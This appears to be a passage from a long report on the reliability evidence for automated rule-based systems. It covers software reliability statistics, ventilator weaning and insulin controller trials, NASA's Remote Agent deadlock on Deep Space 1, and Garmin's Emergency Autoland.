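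Littlewood proposed estimating the probability that such a backup has no design faults at all, since engineers may be able to prove a very simple device correct. Suppose the main system fails once in 10,000 demands and there is a 1 in 100 chance that the backup is imperfect. Even if an imperfect backup always failed together with the main system, both would fail on only one demand in a million (1/10,000 × 1/100). This assumes that the main system's failures are unrelated to whether the backup is perfect, which is much easier to believe than that two complex programs fail independently. The calculation covers only design faults, so the engineers must still account for physical failures such as a jammed valve.

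### Records from earlier use

Suppliers sometimes offer a record of past operation instead of testing. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a typical client who has logged about 100 million failure-free hours on an operating system and wants to use it for a function at safety integrity level 3. That level allows at most one dangerous failure in 10 million hours, which takes only 30 million failure-free hours to show under the 3/p rule. But they argue that such "proven in use" claims usually fail because the rule's assumptions don't hold.

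One of their conditions is that the distribution of inputs in the new use must be identical to that in the old one, not just similar. Some software stops doing its normal job when a special combination of inputs switches it into maintenance mode. If that combination never occurred at the old sites but occasionally occurs at the new one, the software will fail there, even though the inputs match in every other respect. Hidden influences can also make software fail. In another of their cases, a developer assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS, but it soon stopped working properly when they switched on a GPS jammer.

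Each demand must also start with nothing left over from the last one. Rule bases can easily violate this, because their working facts persist until something removes them. The boiler-room controller never removes the conclusion "there is a leak", so its response to a second leak depends on the first. Clearing the working facts after each demand would solve this, provided someone verifies that the clearing works.

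Finally, the log must include every failure. This is hard to ensure for unattended systems, since a missed surge of dirty water may pass without harm or anybody noticing. If the log includes only half of the failures, the clean record has to be twice as long, or 12,000 demands for the water works. To make this adjustment, the owners would need to know what fraction of failures the log includes.

Changing even one rule weakens the record of failure-free operation, because the new rule may fire before an old one or supply a fact that triggers others. Littlewood's cautious policy after a repair is to treat the program as new and count only the failure-free demands since the change. If the owners of 100 water works revise the rules every year, no version ever collects more than 2,000 demands. Even if none of those demands fails, they support an upper limit of 15 failures in 10,000 demands, which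 is three times too high. XCON grew by thousands of rules in six years and could hardly have built up a long record under this policy.

Keeping the old record after a failure can be stricter than starting again. Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work by Littlewood and David Wright, who kept the record, counted the failure and assumed that the repair had achieved nothing. Under that rule, one failure in the example with 4,602 clean demands raises the total to 9,229. An assessor who distrusts the repair could apply both rules and use the longer test.

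### An expert system inside an aircraft's reliability model

Even a well-supported error rate doesn't settle whether an expert system makes the whole machine safer. Beaton, Adams and Harrison (1989) analyzed this question for NASA in *Reliability and Performance Evaluation of Systems Containing Embedded Rule-Based Expert Systems*, using a simplified fighter aircraft. The aircraft had four control surfaces and could fly with any three. A fast fault detector disabled any surface that seemed to have failed, but it sometimes raised a false alarm. A 16-rule expert system then spent a few seconds reviewing the alarm, using small test maneuvers, and could put the surface back into use.

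The team used a Markov model, which lists the states a system can be in and the probability of moving from each state to the others in a short interval. Without the expert system, the model had three states: all surfaces in use, one surface removed, and aircraft lost. The expert system added two more, a false alarm under review and a real failure under review. Its effect on the aircraft depended on the probability that it corrected a false alarm and the probability that it overruled a real one. The team calculated both from assumed error rates for the measurements and the rules, and a simulation gave nearly the same values.

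The expert system made the aircraft less reliable at every setting, even though it was always more likely to correct a false alarm than to overrule a real one. The aircraft can fly without the one surface that a false alarm disables, but returning a failed surface to use causes the loss of the aircraft. With the team's failure rates and a perfect fault detector, eliminating every false alarm would prevent about 2.6 losses per billion one-hour flights. Real failures occur on about 40,000 of those flights, so the expert system would have to overrule fewer than about 7 in 100,000 real alarms to avoid making the aircraft less reliable. By the 3/p rule, proving that would take roughly 46,000 tests without an error, each with a real failure.

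Beaton and colleagues had spent only about a month designing the expert system and expected it to perform poorly, so the result doesn't show how reliable expert systems are in general. Their method assumes a reasonably good model of the system's operating conditions and no errors in the inference engine or the software. It can expose a bad design before anyone flies it. A favorable result would be weaker evidence than an unfavorable one, because the calculated risk leaves out any kind of damage missing from the model.

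## The record in medical devices that act on patients

Two kinds of medical device use coded clinical expertise to change a patient's treatment without waiting for approval, and researchers have compared the results with ordinary care. They are ventilators running SmartCare, a program from the German company Dräger that gradually reduces breathing support, and automated insulin pumps. Diagnostic programs such as DXplain only advise, and the fighter aircraft's expert system acted only inside a mathematical model.

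### How SmartCare lowers a ventilator's support

A ventilator pushes air through a tube into the lungs of someone who cannot breathe well enough alone. As the patient recovers, staff reduce the support in steps, a process called weaning. Weaning takes up about 40 percent of a patient's time on the machine, according to the plan for a Canadian trial, *Wean Earlier and Automatically with New technology (the WEAN study)* (Burns, Meade and colleagues, 2009). Long ventilation can cause pneumonia and weaken the breathing muscles, but if staff remove the tube too early, they may have to put it back.

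SmartCare is an expert system in the ordinary sense, and University Hospital Schleswig-Holstein's trial registry entry, *Automatic Control of Pressure Support Ventilation in Surgical Intensive Care Units*, describes it as one. Staff first enter the patient's weight, the type of tube and humidifier, and whether the patient has chronic lung disease or a neurological disorder. The device then measures how often the patient breathes, the volume of each breath and the carbon dioxide in the exhaled air.

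For a 70-kilogram patient with neither condition, SmartCare classifies breathing as normal if the rate is 15 to 30 breaths a minute, each breath is above 300 milliliters and carbon dioxide is below 55 mmHg. The carbon dioxide limit rises to 65 mmHg for patients with chronic lung disease. Every two to five minutes, SmartCare averages its measurements and gives the patient one of eight diagnoses, including normal ventilation. It then adjusts the pressure to keep or bring the patient within the limits.

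Once the pressure is low enough and the patient's breathing is normal, SmartCare starts a test of 30 minutes to two hours at that pressure. If the patient passes, the screen shows that the patient is "ready for separation from ventilator".

Staff decide whether to remove the tube. They also set the oxygen concentration, which SmartCare's designers deliberately left to them, and the pressure that keeps the lungs open between breaths. SmartCare can't begin its test until staff have lowered that pressure to 5 centimeters of water or less. None of its three measurements shows how much oxygen is in the blood, so SmartCare could diagnose "normal ventilation" in a patient who is short of oxygen. The boiler-room controller had a similar gap, since it had no rule for shutting off the gas.

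### Trials against staff-led weaning

Burns and colleagues summarize two early trials, one in five European centers and one in a single Australian unit. Schädler, Engel and colleagues (2012) tested SmartCare on surgical patients in Germany (*Automatic Control of Pressure Support for Ventilator Weaning*). Taniguchi, Victor and colleagues (2015) compared it with manual weaning led by physiotherapists in a Brazilian hospital (*Smart Care™ versus respiratory physiotherapy–driven manual weaning for critically ill adult patients*). All four trials randomly assigned patients to the two methods. They measured different things, so the rows of the table are not comparable.

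| Trial | Patients | Median measured | SmartCare | Staff | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 144 | Stay in intensive care | 12 days | 15.5 days | Yes |
| Australia | 102 | Time to successful removal of the tube | 43 hours | 40 hours | No |
| Germany | 300 | Total time on the ventilator | 31 hours | 39 hours | No |
| Brazil | 70 | Time from start of weaning to removal of the tube | 110 minutes | 60 minutes | Yes |

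Staffing probably explains much of the contrast between the European and Australian results. In the European trial, staff using the usual weaning methods checked one to three times a day whether a patient was ready to come off the ventilator. In the Australian unit, every patient had a nurse at all hours, and most of the nurses had a specialist qualification. SmartCare's main advantage may be that it reassesses the patient every few minutes, which a nurse who is always at the bedside can also do.

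In a German trial, SmartCare patients started their first breathing test after a median of 1 hour, compared with 9 hours under a written protocol, but this did not significantly shorten their total time on the ventilator. Among the 132 heart surgery patients, those on SmartCare came off the ventilator sooner, after 24 hours instead of 35. This result comes from one subgroup of a trial with no clear overall effect, so it needs confirmation.

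The Brazilian result is partly due to SmartCare's stricter rule for removing the breathing tube. Physiotherapists typically removed it while the pressure between breaths was still 8 centimeters of water, but in SmartCare patients the pressure typically came down to 5 first. Two patients in each group of 35 needed the tube put back, so the extra caution showed no benefit, though the groups were too small to reveal a modest one. The SmartCare group also had more unrelated complications, such as bleeding, which may have caused some of the delay. Total time on the ventilator did not differ significantly.

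The pooled trial results are more favorable. Rose, Schultz and colleagues (2015), in *Automated versus non-automated weaning for reducing the duration of mechanical ventilation*, estimated that SmartCare shortened weaning by 28 percent, with a plausible range of 7 to 49 percent. In trials of surgical patients, they found no benefit across all automated systems.

The latest update, *Automated versus non-automated weaning for reducing the duration of mechanical ventilation* (Rose, Schultz and colleagues, 2025), covers 62 trials with 5,052 patients. Automated systems shortened ventilation by 24 percent, or 1.7 days for adults according to NEJM Clinician, and reduced the need to put the breathing tube back by about a quarter. But these figures combine eleven systems that work in different ways, so they don't measure the effect of SmartCare itself.

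*Effect of Automated Closed-Loop Ventilation vs Protocolized Conventional Ventilation on Ventilator-Free Days* (2026), a large trial published after the review's search, found less benefit. It tested INTELLiVENT-ASV, another company's system, which adjusts more of the ventilator's settings, on 1,201 patients in the Netherlands and Switzerland, about four times as many as in the German trial. Patients had a median of 16.7 days alive and off the ventilator in the first 28 days with automatic control and 16.3 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both groups followed standard protocols for ventilation, sedation and weaning, so the comparison was again with well-organized care.

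### What the trials leave open about safety

The trials mostly measured speed. Goossen, Schultz and colleagues (2024) reviewed 51 trials of automatic ventilation, including ten of SmartCare, in *Effects of closed loop ventilation on ventilator settings*. They rated patients' outcomes as better with SmartCare in six of the ten trials, no different in two and worse in one. The remaining trial did not report outcomes. Five of the ten found no difference in safety, and the other five did not report on it. Goossen and colleagues thought that researchers had probably either not collected adverse events systematically or not published them.

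Deaths are harder to overlook. In the 2025 review, about 17 percent of the 3,620 patients with mortality data died, and automation made little or no difference. The plausible range runs from an 18 percent reduction in deaths to a 7 percent increase, or from about 31 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients to 12 more. This makes a large increase in deaths unlikely, but it can't establish a failure rate anywhere near the 5 in 10,000 that the unattended water works required.

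No trial estimates SmartCare's probability of failure on demand either. A demand might be an occasion when a tiring patient needs more support within a few minutes. To estimate this probability, researchers would have to count those occasions and check what the device did on each. Many small gains could shorten the average stay even if the device made a few dangerous mistakes.

### How far an intensive-care bed is unattended

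SmartCare changes the pressure without anyone approving each change. In the Australian trial, it made a median of 34 changes per patient, while the nurses made 7. If it lowers the pressure too far, the patient usually starts breathing faster, monitors sound an alarm and a nurse can change the setting. SmartCare can run through the night, but staff are on duty then too, so most of its work is automatic but supervised.

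In the Australian trial, the staff stepped in and departed from the protocol for about one SmartCare patient in seven because unstable breathing repeatedly drove the support up to high levels. Many of these patients might have come to no harm if SmartCare had continued, but the trial can't show that because it tested SmartCare and the nurses working together.

The Canadian plan required a lot of human work in addition to the rules. Patients could enter the trial only after at least an hour of stable breathing with moderate support, and the researchers excluded people with severe heart failure or certain nerve and muscle diseases. They capped the total pressure at 35 centimeters of water. If a patient reached that cap three times in an hour despite treatment, staff could switch to another kind of ventilation. After surgery to place a breathing tube through the neck, staff had to re-enter the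 patient's details because the type of tube affects the threshold for the breathing test.

SmartCare has run for long periods under these conditions. Burns and colleagues mention an earlier study of 42 patients in which it controlled ventilation for up to 12 days and identified patients as ready for a breathing test sooner than their doctors did. This is good evidence for letting it adjust the pressure while the nurse does something else, but much weaker evidence for running it with no nurse on duty.

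### Fuzzy rules in an insulin pump

A person with type 1 diabetes may depend on an automatic device while asleep, with no nurse nearby. The disease destroys the cells that make insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. Too much insulin can cause confusion, seizures, unconsciousness or death. Doctors call low blood glucose severe when the person needs someone else's help to recover. Too little insulin for several hours can lead to ketoacidosis, a potentially fatal buildup in the blood of acids from the breakdown of fat.

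An automated insulin system consists of a glucose sensor under the skin, an insulin pump and a controller that sets the dose. A typical sensor takes a reading every five minutes, or 288 a day. Researchers usually report time in range, the share of the day that glucose is between 70 and 180 milligrams per deciliter.

Dermawan and Purbayanto (2022), in *An overview of advancements in closed-loop artificial pancreas system*, describe three kinds of controller. A proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller uses a fixed formula:

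insulin rate = A × (glucose − target) + B × (accumulated past difference) + C × (rate of change)

Engineers choose the constants A, B and C. The second kind, model predictive control, uses a mathematical model of the body to forecast the effects of different doses, then chooses the dose with the best forecast. A fuzzy controller instead uses dosing rules from diabetes clinicians.

Dermawan and Purbayanto describe a fuzzy controller whose rules refer to the glucose level, how fast it is changing and whether the change is speeding up. If each quantity had five labels, from "very low" to "very high", there would be 125 combinations. A clinician could read the rule for each, and a computer could confirm that none was missing.

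The controller blends the rules that apply, as in the earlier room fan example. In a hypothetical case, glucose is rising and has reached 190, which counts as "high" to degree 0.7 and "acceptable" to degree 0.3. If the rule for high and rising glucose raises the insulin rate by 50 percent, and the rule for acceptable and rising glucose raises it by 10 percent, the controller raises it by 38 percent.

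Researchers at Schneider Children's Medical Center in Israel developed MD-Logic, which works on this principle. According to *Reduced Worries of Hypoglycaemia, High Satisfaction, and Increased Perceived Ease of Use* (Ziegler, Liberman and colleagues, 2015), it also has personal settings, a learning algorithm and a separate alarm module. The learning algorithm makes verification harder, because checking the clinicians' rules does not cover everything the controller may later learn about a wearer.

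Medtronic's MiniMed 780G, a widely used commercial pump, combines fuzzy logic with conventional control. A PID formula adjusts the background supply of insulin, and a component based on MD-Logic adds correction doses when glucose stays high and the background supply is not enough. The 780G's results are therefore only partly evidence about coded clinical expertise.

### Nights at home and years of use

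Researchers first tested MD-Logic outside hospitals at night, when there are no meals and little exercise to disturb glucose. *Nocturnal Glucose Control with an Artificial Pancreas at a Diabetes Camp* (Phillip and colleagues, 2013) reports a trial with 56 young people at three camps. Each spent one night with MD-Logic and another with a pump and sensor but no automatic control. Glucose fell below 63 milligrams per deciliter 7 times on the MD-Logic nights and 22 times on the other nights. This was still a supervised test, because staff at a camp can help if something goes wrong.

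Ziegler and colleagues report on the next step, a home study in Israel, Slovenia and Germany in which 75 people used MD-Logic for four nights and an ordinary pump with a sensor for another four. Interim results showed fewer episodes of low blood sugar and fewer alarms with MD-Logic. All participants lived with another adult, and the study excluded anyone who had had severe low blood sugar or ketoacidosis in the previous month. These precautions were reasonable, but they mean the results don't cover people who live alone or have had either problem recently.

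The study covered about 300 nights with MD-Logic. Even if no severe lows occurred, the 3/p rule would support only an upper limit of about one severe low per 100 nights, or three or four a year for someone who used the device every night.

Ziegler and colleagues mainly asked how people felt about the device. On a scale from 0 to 4, average worry about low glucose fell from 1.04 to 0.90, and satisfaction averaged 3.02. These scores matter for whether people keep wearing the device, but they are not evidence that it is safe. People who trust a device more than its record justifies may check it too rarely.

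The main American trial of the 780G followed 157 people for about three months. Their time in range rose from 69 to 75 percent, or about 80 more minutes a day. The trial had no separate control group, so some of the gain may have come from the extra attention participants received.

Severe events are too rare for trials of this size to measure. *Hybrid closed-loop insulin therapy and risk of severe hypoglycaemia and diabetic ketoacidosis in young people* (Karges et al., 2025) used the records of almost 14,000 patients aged 2 to 20. About half used automated systems, and the others used pumps without automatic control.

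| Outcome | Automatic control | No automatic control |
|---|---|---|
| Time in range | 64% | 52% |
| Severe lows per 100 patient-years | 5.6 | 6.6 |
| Ketoacidosis per 100 patient-years | 1.7 | 1.0 |

The difference in severe lows could be due to chance, but the difference in ketoacidosis was too large for that. Doctors had not assigned the systems at random, so patients at higher risk may have been more likely to get automatic control. A mechanical fault is also a plausible cause. If the pump's tube comes loose or blocks, the controller increases the dose as glucose rises, but no insulin reaches the body. A wearer who relies on the device may notice the problem late.

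These figures cover several makes of pump, most of which do not use fuzzy rules, but they are the closest thing to a failure rate for automatic insulin delivery in daily life. One case of ketoacidosis in about 57 patient-years may be acceptable for a treatment that improves glucose control for most of the day. But patients and parents were watching for trouble, so the rate may be higher for a device that nobody watches.

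### Removing the announcement of meals

Most automated pumps still need the wearer to enter how much carbohydrate is in a meal, and they then give a large dose before the wearer eats. Engineers call this a hybrid closed loop. A fully closed loop has no such step, so the controller has to infer a meal from rising glucose.

The difficulty is timing, because glucose can rise steeply within half an hour of a meal, while insulin injected under the skin takes an hour or more to reach its full effect. A controller that waits for clear signs of a meal doses too late. If it then gives a large dose to catch up, the insulin, which the pump cannot remove, may still be acting after the meal has been absorbed.

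Meal announcements carry their own risks. People forget to make them, misjudge the carbohydrate, or announce a meal and then don't eat it. The last mistake can cause dangerously low blood sugar, and a fully closed loop removes it by not using announcements. Because people forget, engineers must design even hybrid systems to handle unannounced meals.

Dermawan and Purbayanto describe a comparison that included an unannounced meal. Predictive control kept glucose in range nearly 75 percent of the time and did better than a PID controller. A critic replied that the result applied only to the PID controller tested. Researchers designed the CLOSE IT trial to compare, in everyday life, adults who announce their meals with adults who don't. All of them use the Android Artificial Pancreas System, a free program that patients and volunteers wrote.

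Leaving out meal announcements reportedly reduces time in range by 3 to 6 percentage points, or 43 to 86 minutes a day, with DBLG2, a controller from the French company Diabeloop. That is a modest loss for someone who often forgets to announce meals, but a careful user would lose more than they gained unless they valued the freedom highly. The average doesn't show whether the lost time was spent slightly above the range or dangerously below it.

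These controllers differ in how much they rely on rules.

| Controller | How it chooses a dose |
|---|---|
| MD-Logic | Fuzzy rules from clinicians, adapted to the wearer |
| MiniMed 780G | PID formula for background insulin, fuzzy rules for corrections |
| Android Artificial Pancreas System | Simple forecasts, followed by a list of if-then conditions |
| DBLG2 | Mainly a mathematical model that predicts glucose |

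The DBLG2 figure is therefore evidence about mathematical prediction, and only indirect evidence about what clinicians' rules could do without announcements.

A fully closed-loop pump mode gained European approval in January 2026, so its use is no longer limited to trials. Despite its name, the mode removes one routine task and leaves most of the supervision to the wearer, who still has to replace the sensor and tubing, respond to alarms and eat sugar when glucose falls too low.

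### Why these uses are manageable

An insulin controller's task is much narrower than MYCIN's was. It monitors mainly glucose and adjusts one drug, so engineers can test nearly every combination of glucose level and trend in a simulator. SmartCare's task is also narrow, since it uses three measurements to adjust mainly one setting.

Both devices also get quick feedback. If an insulin controller gives slightly too little insulin, the next readings show it and the controller can correct the dose, whereas a doctor who follows a wrong diagnosis may not find out for days. The frequent readings produce a log of about 105,000 entries per wearer each year, so engineers can find errors that did no harm.

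Dose limits help when a sensor reading is wrong. If someone sleeps on the sensor, the pressure can produce a falsely low reading, and the pump may stop delivering insulin. An hour without insulin does little harm. A falsely high reading is more dangerous because it leads to extra insulin, so a cap on the dose matters more then.

If the glucose sensor fails, an automated insulin pump can return to a preset background rate. This is safer than stopping the pump for the night, which would eventually cause ketoacidosis. But the fallback works only if the system detects the failure, and the preset rate may be wrong for someone who is ill or has just exercised. The fallback is therefore only a temporary measure, and a person eventually has to fix the problem.

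Alarms alert that person when the device needs help. Ziegler and colleagues explain that MD-Logic sounds its alarm when withholding insulin will no longer be enough to prevent an approaching low. At that point the wearer needs sugar, which the pump can't provide. The alarm generally relies on the same glucose sensor as the dosing rules, so a false normal reading can make both fail, just as the shared chlorine sensor could at the water works.

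Symptoms give the wearer a partly independent check on the device, but this check is weakest when the device is closest to running unattended. Many people feel shaky or sweaty when their glucose is low, and thirsty when it is high. Sleep can hide these signs, though, and some people lose the early warnings after years of diabetes. A young child may not recognize them.

A system with good rules can also fail because of equipment faults. In the Brazilian trial, Taniguchi and colleagues recorded three technical problems among the 35 SmartCare patients and none in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. Two involved calibrating the carbon dioxide sensor. In the third, an agitated patient breathed so fast that it interfered with lowering the support.

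In 2024 Medtronic warned users of its 600 and 700 series insulin pumps, which include the 780G, that a fall or knock could damage the electrical parts and shorten the battery's life. The US Food and Drug Administration put the recall in its most serious class because a pump with a dead battery delivers no insulin. The remedy relied on wearers to watch for battery warnings and carry spare batteries.

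## The record in spacecraft, aircraft and industrial plants

Engineers have built programs that take full control of space probes, which nobody can reach, and of aircraft whose pilots have collapsed, which few passengers could land. Someone who wears an insulin pump, by contrast, can usually deal with a dead battery. Engineers have also automated computer centers, physics experiments, cement kilns and metro lines, mainly to run them better or with fewer staff.

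These records measure different things. Uptime is the share of time an installation works as intended, and a program can have very high uptime without ever encountering the rare danger that would test its safety.

| Case | Environment | Safe state | People available | What the record measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Agent, 1999 | Space probe between planets | Idle in a standby configuration | Engineers on Earth, around the clock | Abilities shown in about a day |
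| Emergency Autoland, 2025 | Small aircraft in an emergency | Stopped on a runway, engines off | Two conscious pilots, air traffic controllers | Safety, in one use |
| Expert Operator, 1989 | Company computer center | Jobs wait until staff return | No operator on weekends and off-shifts | Uptime, without figures |
| ALEPH and ZEUS, 1990s | Particle physics experiments | Data recording stops | Shift crew | Uptime |
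| Fuzzy kiln control | Cement plant | No quick one, so operators take over | Control-room operators | Uptime and steady running |
| Driverless metros | Closed track | Train stopped | Control-center staff | Uptime and safety |

### A day in control of a spacecraft

In May 1999 a program called the Remote Agent controlled NASA's probe Deep Space 1. Ground staff normally send a probe a long list of timed commands. The Remote Agent received goals instead, such as running the ion engine for at most 12 hours, and generated the commands on board. It controlled the engine, the camera, navigation, the system that points the spacecraft, and a set of power switches (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000, *Remote Agent Experiment*).

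The program had three main parts. A planner turned goals into a schedule. For example, navigation required pictures of asteroids, and the planner's model of the spacecraft included the rule that the camera must point at an asteroid to photograph it, so the planner added a turn to the schedule. An executive broke each task into commands, sent them and checked their effects. If it could not carry out the plan, it put the spacecraft into a standby configuration and requested a new plan. The third part, Livingstone, diagnosed faults by comparing sensor readings with a model of how the components behave. It inferred which component had failed and recommended a repair.

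Bernard and colleagues contrast the Remote Agent's design with expert systems, in which programmers write rules for results they have worked out beforehand. But the Remote Agent also kept expert knowledge separate from general inference programs, and Buchanan considered this separation the main organizing principle of expert systems. The Remote Agent is best seen as a large, model-based system related to the rule bases described so far.

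The team ran more than 300 tests on simple simulators and repeated them for six versions of the software. They ran only about a dozen on equipment that included real flight hardware, which was scarce and could not run faster than real time. The planner's tests covered every pair of input values but missed a problem that depended on three values together: the engine's start-up time, the time until the next navigation session and the length of a turn. The testers had also assumed that turns took at most 20 minutes, but some took more than an hour.

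Shortly before the flight, the team identified 25 moments when the shape of the plan would change and ran 88 tests around them. The results implied that the planner would fail to find a plan in time for about 0.5 percent of the 172,800 possible starting times. The team prepared a procedure for continuing the experiment if this happened. By then they were reluctant to fix anything because every fix required another round of testing. A review board rejected 18 of 66 requested changes, often choosing to avoid the situation that triggered a bug instead of fixing it.

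The first run began at 11:04 a.m. on Monday, May 17. The team simulated a camera switch stuck on, and the Remote Agent responded with a new plan that left the camera on. It then turned the probe to photograph asteroids. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, by Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, notes that communication with the probe was impossible during this imaging. Nobody could correct the program during those periods, although the spacecraft's own fault protection could still switch it off.

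At about seven the next morning, engineers noticed that the Remote Agent had not ordered the ion engine to stop. The spacecraft was healthy, but the plan had stopped advancing. The engineers used low-level commands to collect information and then ended the run, with about 70 percent of the experiment's objectives complete.

### The deadlock that testing missed

Two tasks inside the executive were each waiting for a signal from the other, a condition called deadlock. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, traced it to a gap between two instructions:

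1. The first task checked a counter and found that no new signal had arrived, so it prepared to pause until the next one.
2. A signal arrived just before the pause began. The counter went up, but the task had already checked it.
3. The task paused and missed the signal.
4. The second task waited for a reply that the first could no longer send.

Programmers can prevent this by making the check and the pause a single step that nothing can interrupt.

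Havelund's group at NASA had found the same kind of error two years earlier, when they used model checking on another part of the executive. They spent about 12 person-weeks reducing 3,000 lines of code to a 500-line model, and about a week checking it. Searching each version of the model took at most 20 seconds. The group found five programming errors. Four arose because tasks interrupted each other in unexpected ways, and the fifth only made some code run twice. The developers thought testing would probably not have found them.

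One of those errors had the same pattern as the deadlock in flight. Developers repeated this known error in code they wrote after the 1997 check had ended, and nobody extended the check to cover that code. The group had set out to evaluate model checking and did not have the staff to verify the whole program.

Ordinary tests did not reveal the deadlock, although the two tasks had raced each other thousands of times on the ground and the system had run for over 300 hours on a flight testbed. If there were 3,000 clean races, the 3/p rule would support a limit of one deadlock in 1,000, but only if flight conditions matched those on the ground. The order in which tasks run depends on the operating system and on whatever else the computer is doing, so the timing in flight could differ even though the program was the same. Ladkin and Littlewood raised this problem of hidden influences on software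 with a long clean record.

After the flight, Havelund's group tested whether model checking could have found the error. Some members, who didn't know where it was, picked out about 700 suspicious lines on a Friday and Saturday, and by Sunday others had a model that reproduced the deadlock. The error's similarity to the 1997 one helped them considerably, so this search makes the method look faster than it would be on an unfamiliar error.

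The Remote Agent's team had found the cause and written a repair by late Tuesday, but the managers of Deep Space 1 refused to send it because it had not had enough testing. They accepted a new six-hour run, which the team designed and tested overnight. It went ahead on Friday with the original error still in the program. A different fault then occurred when a message about the state of the ion engine was lost, so the program's record of the engine no longer matched the real engine. The mismatch did no harm, and the run completed the remaining objectives.

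Nayak and colleagues could therefore report that the experiment met 100 percent of its objectives, which were to demonstrate abilities such as making a new plan after a failure. But the result was poor as a test of reliability, because a deadlock and a lost message occurred in little more than a day of control.

The deadlock did little damage because people were watching. The project had allowed only about 12 hours of thrust to keep the probe on course for an asteroid in July. If the engine had kept running unattended, the probe might have missed the asteroid. Fault protection could disable the Remote Agent with a single command, but it did not do so because the spacecraft appeared healthy.

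### What spacecraft decide for themselves by 2026

Later missions gave software more freedom where a bad decision would do little harm. On NASA's Perseverance rover, a program called AEGIS finds rocks in camera images, ranks them by features such as size, shape and brightness, and takes detailed measurements of the best ones. *Endurance Science Workshop 2023 Final Report* (2025) cites it as an example of a spacecraft making scientific decisions on its own. If AEGIS picks an uninteresting rock, scientists lose some observing time, but the rover is in no danger.

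Perseverance can also steer itself around obstacles, but people still choose where it should go. *The Importance of Adaptive Decision-Making for Autonomous Long-Range Planetary Surface Mobility* (2024) describes how experts draft long routes by hand from orbital images, while other planners regularly judge the nearby terrain from the rover's pictures. Early in the mission, planners rejected a kilometer-long drive through a rugged area called Séítah and chose a longer way around, where they expected the navigation software to drive faster. They based this expectation mainly on earlier automatic drives over similar ground.

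Some planned missions would rely less on people. Endurance, a proposed Moon rover, would have to drive with little or no human intervention. *Planning, scheduling, and execution on the Moon* (Rabideau, Dhamani and colleagues, 2025) presents software for CADRE, a lunar technology demonstration, that both plans activities and carries them out, as the Remote Agent did. But mission plans are not evidence of reliability, and Mars rovers have normally waited for people on Earth to make high-stakes, irreversible choices, such as which long route to take.

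### How Emergency Autoland lands an aircraft

Garmin's Emergency Autoland takes over a small aircraft when the pilot cannot fly it. Airliners have landed automatically for decades, but they do so with trained pilots on board, duplicate equipment and special radio guidance at the airport. Autoland works at thousands of airports that have a suitable satellite-based approach, and it is designed for flights where nobody on board can help. The sequence below combines the FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview* with accounts from Twin & Turbine, an aviation magazine, and The Air Current, an industry news service.

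1. A pilot or passenger presses a button, or the system activates itself. It does this if the aircraft flies erratically, or makes an automatic emergency descent after losing cabin pressure, and the pilot does not respond.
2. The autopilot keeps the wings level or climbs away from terrain. The system broadcasts a Mayday message and waits 25 seconds so that controllers can move other traffic.
3. In under a second, it scores the surrounding airports on factors such as weather, runway length, terrain, fuel and whether the airport has a control tower. It chooses the most suitable one.
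4. It flies there around known terrain and bad weather, and circles if it arrives too high. If the weather changes, it can choose another airport.
5. At the start of the final approach, it commits to landing. It cannot go around, which means breaking off the landing and trying again.
6. Close to the ground, it uses a radar altimeter to time the moment when it raises the nose. After touchdown it brakes, steers along the runway and shuts down the engines.

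Autoland removes the need for a pilot, but controllers still have to clear the way for it. It does not check notices of closed runways, avoid other aircraft or follow controllers' instructions, and it has no information about people or vehicles on the runway. If the GPS signal disappears, the aircraft flies straight ahead and does not try to land until the signal returns. *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (Sweeney and Ali, 2025) reports, citing Garmin's website, that Autoland also can't cope with mechanical problems, an empty fuel tank or jammed controls.

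Garmin Autoland's choice of airport resembles an expert system's reasoning. According to Plane & Pilot's *Teaching Garmin Autoland To Think Like A Pilot*, the engineers asked how pilots make this decision, then wrote decision trees and gave each factor a weight. Test pilots reviewed the choices until they agreed with them. The weights are heuristics that hold expert knowledge, and each aircraft manufacturer sets its own. Piper, for example, wanted a runway of 5,000 feet for its M600, but would accept 4,500 if there was nothing better.

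Scoring a list of airports, as Autoland does, takes far less inference than working through a chain of hundreds of interacting rules, and separate control programs fly the aircraft. A good record for Autoland would therefore support the use of other systems that choose from a short list using a few well-defined factors, but it would provide little evidence about the reliability of a large diagnostic program.

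### One real emergency

Autoland's first complete use in a real emergency came on December 20, 2025. A twin-engine King Air B200 had left Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers when it suddenly lost cabin pressure at 23,000 feet. The pilots put on oxygen masks. The emergency descent and Autoland systems then engaged automatically, flew the aircraft to an airport near Denver and landed it safely.

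During the flight, Autoland announced "pilot incapacitation" over the radio, although both pilots were conscious. King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation* quotes the operator as saying that the pilots left the system on because they faced cloud, ice, mountains and an unexplained pressure loss, and were ready to take over if it malfunctioned. The false message came from the system's standard announcement. Autoland cannot detect unconsciousness directly, so its designers relied on indirect signs, such as a pilot's failure to respond. The braking logic of the A320 at Warsaw had also relied on indirect signs, but Autoland's error did no apparent harm.

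The presence of able pilots matters more for the safety argument. The approved flight manual limits Autoland to emergencies caused by pilot incapacitation. Garmin told The Air Current that it had certified the system to a lower reliability standard than airliner systems because an aircraft that has lost its pilot would probably crash without it. Neither Garmin nor the FAA gave the figures.

Suppose, for illustration, that Autoland fails on 1 landing in 100, while two fit pilots would crash in 1 of 10,000 similar emergencies. Passengers with an unconscious pilot would be much safer using it. Fit pilots who left it on and could not correct its errors would be 100 times as likely to crash. The crew near Denver could disconnect it, which reduced the danger, but the manual gave them little help. For example, it did not mention that Autoland cannot go around (abandon a landing and climb away).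 The system also restricted which radio frequencies they could use.

One success is very little evidence about the failure rate. By the same calculation as for the water works, it rules out only failure probabilities above 95 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Test flights provide more evidence, and by spring 2019 Garmin had made 800 of them in the M600, with even more landings. If the finished system had made 800 landings without a failure, we could put its failure rate below about 4 in 1,000 at the same confidence, though only in the conditions tested. But the engineers were still developing the system during those flights, so not all of them can count as tests of the finished system.

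The successful landing near Denver shows that the whole sequence can work outside a test program, in bad weather and in a 1984 aircraft retrofitted with the system. The operator flew the aircraft to Oklahoma City the next day, at only 11,000 feet (Thurber, 2025, *King Air B200 Lands After Garmin Autoland Activation*).

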